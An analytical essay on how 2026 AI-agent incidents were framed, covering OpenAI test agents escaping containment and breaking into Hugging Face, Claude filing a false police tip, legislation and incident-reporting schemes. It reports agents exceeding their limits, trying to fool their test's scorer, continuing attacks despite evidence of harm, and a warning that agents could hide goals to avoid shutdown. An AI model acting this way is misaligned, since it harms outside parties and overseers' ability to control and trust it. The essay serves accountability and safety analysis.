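Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), Lieu argued that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". The bill would require large developers to remain able to stop their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

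A kill switch helps only once somebody knows there is something to stop. OpenAI could have ended its test at any time in July, but the people able to do so did not understand what was happening. The requirement is still useful, because OpenAI shut down nearly all running copies of its research model on 23 July but did not find and stop another version until 29 July. The bill would also require companies to report certain incidents and preserve model weights and other records, which might help investigators more than the switch would.

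Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, treats AI agents as dangerous products. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at a hearing on 30 September, as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. His bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

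This proposal addresses the July attack more directly, because it concerns decisions made by people at OpenAI. It could also close the gap that the federal hacking law leaves for reckless access, but the details depend on the bill's text. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reported that, as of early October, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act but had not yet introduced it. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

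Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission objected to humanlike language about AI agents, comparing them to tools. His agency can act on this view under existing law, and its investigation is under way. The comparison fits the Philadelphia tip better than the July attack, since Anthropic had told Claude to perform tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to fill in forms. But Anthropic had not told Claude to pose as a witness, and a company that considers only the instructions it gave would not ask why the model did so.

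| Framing | Who used it | Cause put first | Response | Left in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agent | Lieu; many headlines; AISI in part | An agent that pursues its task beyond its limits | The Kill Switch Act; AISI's tighter test controls | In Lieu's case, the staff who dismissed warnings |
| Faulty tool | Hawley; Ferguson | A product that a company built or used carelessly | Liability for reckless design; demands for documents | The agents' own planning |
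| Human configuration error | Anthropic in July; Meta; Amazon | A wrong setting | Monitoring and vendor checks at Anthropic; peer review at Amazon | Why the agent used its access as it did |
| Training failure | OpenAI in August; Anthropic from September | Behaviour that training encouraged or failed to prevent | New training and tests, as well as stronger containment | The people who set up and supervised the tests |

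### Did the wording drive the response?

The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that the announcement affected its timing. The announcement is less likely to have affected the bill's content, because two days is little time to write a bill with graduated emergency powers and two levels of penalty. Lieu also cited an earlier worry that Anthropic's newest models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department had restricted access to them.

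The senators at Hawley's hearing drew different lessons from the same incidents. Several Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". These differences match the speakers' existing politics more closely than any company's choice of words.

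Hawley uses more than one framing. He calls AI agents products, but he also sponsored a 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. A politician can believe both that a product is defective and that it might escape its maker's control, and can support a separate law for each problem.

Commercial interests seem to explain some of the wording. Ross McKerchar of Sophos, which sells computer security, saw the July attack as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. In its first account of those incidents, Anthropic pointed out that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

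But self-interest explains Anthropic's September account much less well, because the account made the company's models look worse. Anthropic also used the incidents to argue for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, which it already supported, and this may have made the admission easier to publish. But that policy goal does not explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking in the reruns.

Investigators are particularly tempted to stop at an early explanation of "misconfiguration" because the problem appears to be solved once someone has found and changed the wrong setting. Anthropic could easily have justified stopping there in July, but it kept investigating, and what it found changed what it thought it had to repair.

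### Does "rogue" excuse the companies?

In an August column for Fortune, Kamal Ahmed argued, like the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, that "going rogue" is a convenient phrase for AI companies. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also borrowed the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who had used it earlier in the year to describe how designers, deployers and users can each say that someone else is responsible.

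Seth's description was reasonable when Anthropic's July account was the only one available. Anthropic had asked Claude to capture a flag and had set no limits on where to look. The later reruns make his word "exactly" hard to defend, at least for Mythos 5, which continued when it had better evidence that it was harming real people. His wider point, that humanlike language makes the systems harder to control, does not depend on that case.

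The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt by the companies to advertise how powerful their models were. AISI, a government institute that sells no models, discovered one of the incidents through its own security monitoring, which counts against this suspicion.

Those who defend the alarm think that calmer words hide something new. AISI described the behaviour as "unsanctioned" and avoided "rogue", the word Scientific American used for the same events in its headline *AI agents went rogue again*. But AISI also wrote that this was the "first time we have seen risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, warned that future agents could hide their goals to avoid being shut down. If he is right,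 a company that blames every incident on a wrong setting will be unprepared for an agent that looks for ways around its settings even when they are correct.

People who warn of a new danger generally want to give companies more duties. Hobbhahn asked Congress to make developers give independent researchers the same access as employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted developers to share their incident logs with outsiders. Lieu's bill would add heavy fines. Tucker quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compared the companies to the owner of a tiger who fails to lock its cage. On this view, owners who know that an agent is dangerous are more to blame if they are careless with it.

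The critics can answer that future duties don't settle who was at fault in July, and that the word distracts readers from the earlier warnings. Writers who use the word therefore have good reason to say what the company knew, but this objection is weaker evidence that the word itself reduces the blame companies receive. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people who blamed an AI system heavily also blamed a careless developer.

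Hawley accused AI executives of saying that their product is out of control and then adding, "But we're not responsible for it." The companies' published accounts are more careful. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But according to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption". Such an exemption would protect the companies far more than a headline could.

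The word "misconfiguration" can also excuse a company. It suggests a minor slip, often by a contractor or a junior engineer, and lets people avoid asking who trained the model or who decided that a single setting was enough protection. That decision was more serious than the mistake in the setting. Anthropic's own review found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

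## How should an incident account describe intent?

A writer who avoids both "rogue" and "misconfiguration" can still imply intent, or its absence, through the choice of verb. "The agents decided to attack Hugging Face" suggests a deliberate choice, while "the test environment generated unauthorised requests" suggests a mechanical fault. Readers can't learn from either sentence what OpenAI wanted or what its staff knew. An account can cover both, along with the agents' goal, if it treats these as separate facts with separate evidence.

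### Do mental verbs mislead?

Anil Seth, who objected to "going rogue", accepts that people naturally use humanlike language for such complicated systems, but thinks it carries a lot of risk. In the same column, Ahmed adds that models are said to "escape", as if they were prisoners, and to "hallucinate", rather than malfunction, when they get a simple question wrong. Such verbs can hide a human choice. For example, "The agents carried on after the alert of 27 June" is true, but it omits that staff had let them continue.

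Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents' message board as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics criticized Patel for drawing attention away from OpenAI's lax security. Kahn accepted their point but defended the metaphor because it helped non-technical readers understand why the attack was alarming. The word conveys that the agents divided up work and made rules, but it also suggests lasting institutions and members who care about them, for which there is little evidence.

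A better defence of goal language is that it helps people predict what a system will do next. OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, which was sensible if the problem was that "someone exploited a flaw in this service", but the agents found ways around the repairs within days. Someone who had described the problem as "agents with impossible tasks are looking for help wherever they can find it" would have suspected that the repairs might not hold.

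An account can also describe a system's goals while sticking to the facts. METR's president, Chris Painter, wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". He then told the senators in person that the hack was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal" (reported by Liu). METR had the messages and transcripts to support that description.

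The word "rogue" did not stop two members of Congress from questioning OpenAI about its own role. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to the company about a possible "rogue AI model" acting "in defiance of human commands", and asked for its logs and a detailed timeline. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) mentioned agents "going rogue" and then asked for a list of every earlier escape. It cited an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally. In a later letter, Rep. Casar's office pointed to "significant security errors on the part of OpenAI". Lawmakers have staff to look past a phrase, though, so the word may still draw attention away from the company among people who only skim headlines.

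Mental verbs also differ in how much evidence they need. An investigator can check "searched for" or "tried to" against the logs. "Believed" needs evidence of what the agent expected, such as the days the July agents spent trying to fool a check that did not exist. Nobody knows how to verify "felt loyal". *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "propensity" for what models will try to do. The word is useful for describing a model's general tendencies, but it doesn't explain a particular event.

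Words that suggest there was no plan can also mislead. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the models had "accidentally hacked" the company. OpenAI did not intend the hack, but the agents had worked at it for days. A writer who uses "accidentally" or "deliberately" has to make clear whose intent the word describes.

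### Behaviour, then evidence, then confidence

One middle course is to state what the system did, then the evidence for a goal, then how confident the writer is. For the July break-in, the writer would report that about 700 agents took part and that METR's AI analyst found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 it examined. The writer would add that METR considers this interest the main motive, while OpenAI gives more weight to a search for solutions.

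This order would have helped Anthropic in July, when it attributed Claude's attacks to what Claude had believed. If Anthropic had added that its evidence for those beliefs came largely from Claude's own statements, readers could have seen the weakness of that explanation a month before the company did.

An incident account should sometimes list intent as "not established". That would have been the honest entry for why Claude posed as a witness in its false tip to the Philadelphia police.

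*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone cannot show that a model knowingly acted against its developer. It adds that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, as Google DeepMind did for the models that resisted shutdown. But Anthropic's reruns made Mythos 5 look worse. Low confidence about intent is therefore a reason to keep investigating and shouldn't reassure anyone.

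Describing the behaviour first answers a possible objection from defenders of stronger language, that hedging about intent hides the danger. "700 AI agents took part in breaking into another company" is alarming without any claim about what the agents thought or wanted.

### What reporting schemes record

The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news about AI incidents. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, one of its entries, attributes the July attack to "the AI system's malfunction during testing". The OECD defines an incident as harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so the classifier may just have picked the closest of those terms. But "malfunction" suggests that something stopped working, even though the agents hacked effectively.

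The entry has fields for industry, type of harm and severity, but none for intent or knowledge. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers the same attack together with Anthropic's incidents. The reasoning in that entry starts from a news article's concern about the dangers of AI and the need for regulation, so the classification seems to depend partly on which story the classifier read. Both entries carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

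Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice, their reports should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers any failed safeguards. A company could mention in that analysis that its staff had seen warnings, but the code has no separate entry for warnings.

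California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. All but one of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

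The July attack shows how hard that category is to apply. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the attack. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found no comparable effort to fool people. Whether they were deceiving OpenAI depends partly on their goal, which the developer doesn't have to report. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes the wider problem lawmakers face in handling serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

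METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* comes closest to recording an agent's goal. It collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

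These scores should be read with some caution. Twenty-one of the cases come from Anthropic's published safety reports, which probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses as well as how its models behave. Claude Opus 4.7 sets the scores within each severity tier, and seven cases come from its own safety report. The scales also don't cover what the developer knew, so an agent would get the same score whether its developer had ignored ten warnings or received none.

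| Scheme | What the developer wanted | What the developer knew | The agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | No entry | No entry | No entry, though it labels the system's task |
| EU AI Act and code | No separate entry | No separate entry | Could appear in the root-cause analysis |
| SB 53 | Only whether a test was designed to elicit the deception | No entry | Only through deception |
| METR's collection | Records the user's intention instead | No score | Partly, through overreach and deception |

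OpenAI has asked Congress to require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Circumvention is a good trigger for notice because a company can see that a model got around a control long before it understands why. The notice would still need separate questions about what staff wanted and knew.

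### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR published its proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, the day before its own staff first arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They should find out how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they should look for the cause, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned repairs would remove it.

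To answer these questions, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the conditions of the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

METR would also like investigators to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

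METR did not have access to OpenAI's main model or training data, so it could say very little about why training had produced such agents. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, therefore went too far in arguing that the report could not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it. But readers can only weigh METR's statement if the account includes the terms of access.

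Even full access would leave some doubt about the agents' goal. Kahn reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the AI analysis they relied on was "often missing key details". In October, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. If agents can exploit such weaknesses, future investigators may have to work from less reliable records.

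Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. It argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the July behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the dates support the argument.

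METR's questions are mostly about the model. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urges the government to examine systemic failures, which would also include how OpenAI handled its warnings.

### A template

The template below has six entries. Its last column lists material that writers may be tempted to use but that cannot answer the question.

| Entry | What to write | What cannot fill it |
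|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What particular people or teams were trying to bring about | The agents' goal, or whatever training happened to reward |
| Foresight | Who knew what, or could have found it out, and on which day | "The company knew", or facts that emerged only later |
| Instruction | What the prompt asked for and ruled out, and any orders from other agents | What the agents went on to do |
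| Behaviour | What the system did, to whom and when | Motives, or verdicts such as "rogue" |
| Inferred goal | The outcome the behaviour seems to have served, with the evidence, rival explanations and level of confidence | The system's own statements by themselves |
| Contributing factors | Conditions that made the harm possible or more likely | A decision about who is to blame |

Any entry can read "unknown as of this date". On 16 July, Hugging Face would have had to write that for purpose, foresight and instruction, because it did not know whose agents had broken in. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim of such an attack sees what the agents do, but the AI company holds the logs that identify who is running them. The paper proposes putting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it and asking AI companies to search their logs for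 it. That would identify the account behind the agent, and so whom to ask about the missing entries.

Chocron and colleagues also separate intent from blame. They call harm unintentional if the operator did not seek it, whether or not the operator is responsible for it.

### Rewriting a "rogue" paragraph

In a typical paragraph, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 6 August 2026) says that OpenAI's most powerful models "went rogue and hacked" Hugging Face, "roamed the internet unchecked" over four days and also targeted another AI firm's customer. It says that the "rogue AI" used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, and that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

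Here is a version based on the template:

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its AI models could exploit flaws in software. It turned off the filters that normally block dangerous security work, and told each agent to attack one assigned target through one specified weakness. Between 8 and 13 July, agents got onto the internet, used login details they found exposed there, and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers without permission. About 700 agents took part. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in, ordered it or knew about it at the time. But on 27 June, on-call staff had learned that agents in an earlier run of the test were moving through OpenAI's own network, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents were probably looking for information about the test's scoring, as METR, an outside research group, inferred from their messages,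 actions and written reasoning. OpenAI also emphasises that they were searching for solutions. Three conditions made the break-in more likely: some of the tasks may have been impossible, the agents' software service could reach the internet, and OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off.

The new version opens with OpenAI and its purpose. The original mentions OpenAI only as the owner of the models, so someone who read only that paragraph would not learn that the company was running a test.

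An incident account should state what the agents were instructed to do and then what they did, instead of saying that they "went rogue". Readers can then see which limit the agents crossed and decide for themselves whether "rogue" is the right word. Similarly, "roamed" is the wrong word if the agents were looking for something, because it suggests aimless wandering.

"Unchecked" implies that somebody should have been checking, but doesn't identify who. The rewrite instead mentions the unused monitors and the advice of 27 June, as separate facts because the people who gave the advice may have had no say over the monitors.

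This version leaves out the comparison with a felony. The acts are comparable, but most crimes also require a guilty mind, and the paragraph doesn't mention what anyone at OpenAI knew. An opinion piece could make the comparison as an argument after the account.

The rewrite adds the inferred goal and the disagreement about it. The original's writer could only have put "unknown", because METR's findings came out three weeks later. The rewrite also adds the contributing factors, but doesn't rank them because nobody has tested how much each one mattered.

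The result is much longer and less exciting. A newspaper that needs one sentence could write, "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, weeks after staff let an earlier run continue despite an alert." This leaves out the agents' goal, which is the easiest entry to get wrong in a few words.

### What investigators, courts and journalists need

Investigators need the material behind the account, including explanations the writer rejected. They also need technical detail that would be dangerous to publish, since a full description of how the agents got in could help other intruders.

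A court needs the foresight entry to be much more detailed, including who opened which alert and when. It also needs the original messages, because a company's summary of what its staff knew is weak evidence. An account should avoid "knowingly" and "intentionally" except when quoting a legal claim. Both words have technical meanings in law, and a writer who uses them casually may seem to settle a question the court has to decide.

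Journalists need a few plain sentences and a clear statement of what nobody knows yet. For example, Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in a passage quoted by Platformer that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to get information about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". The qualifier "most" is accurate and short. Journalists also need to separate their own verdicts from a company's statements. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that a system "had gone rogue", but OpenAI's post did not use the word "rogue".

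One text cannot serve all three, mainly because of the foresight entry. An engineer may tell an investigator that she misread an alert if she is promised protection, but a court may want her name and her admission. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to leave the episode out of its public account. OpenAI reported the advice of 27 June without explaining it and has not said whether legal caution was the reason.

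The three accounts can still share a dated record of instructions, actions, alerts and decisions. The law could protect what staff tell safety investigators while leaving the original alerts and messages available to courts. American rules on transport accidents similarly separate a factual report from the board's conclusions. Journalists could work from a public version of the record with the dangerous technical details removed. The engineer's explanation would stay with the investigators, but the alert she misread would appear in all three accounts with the same date.
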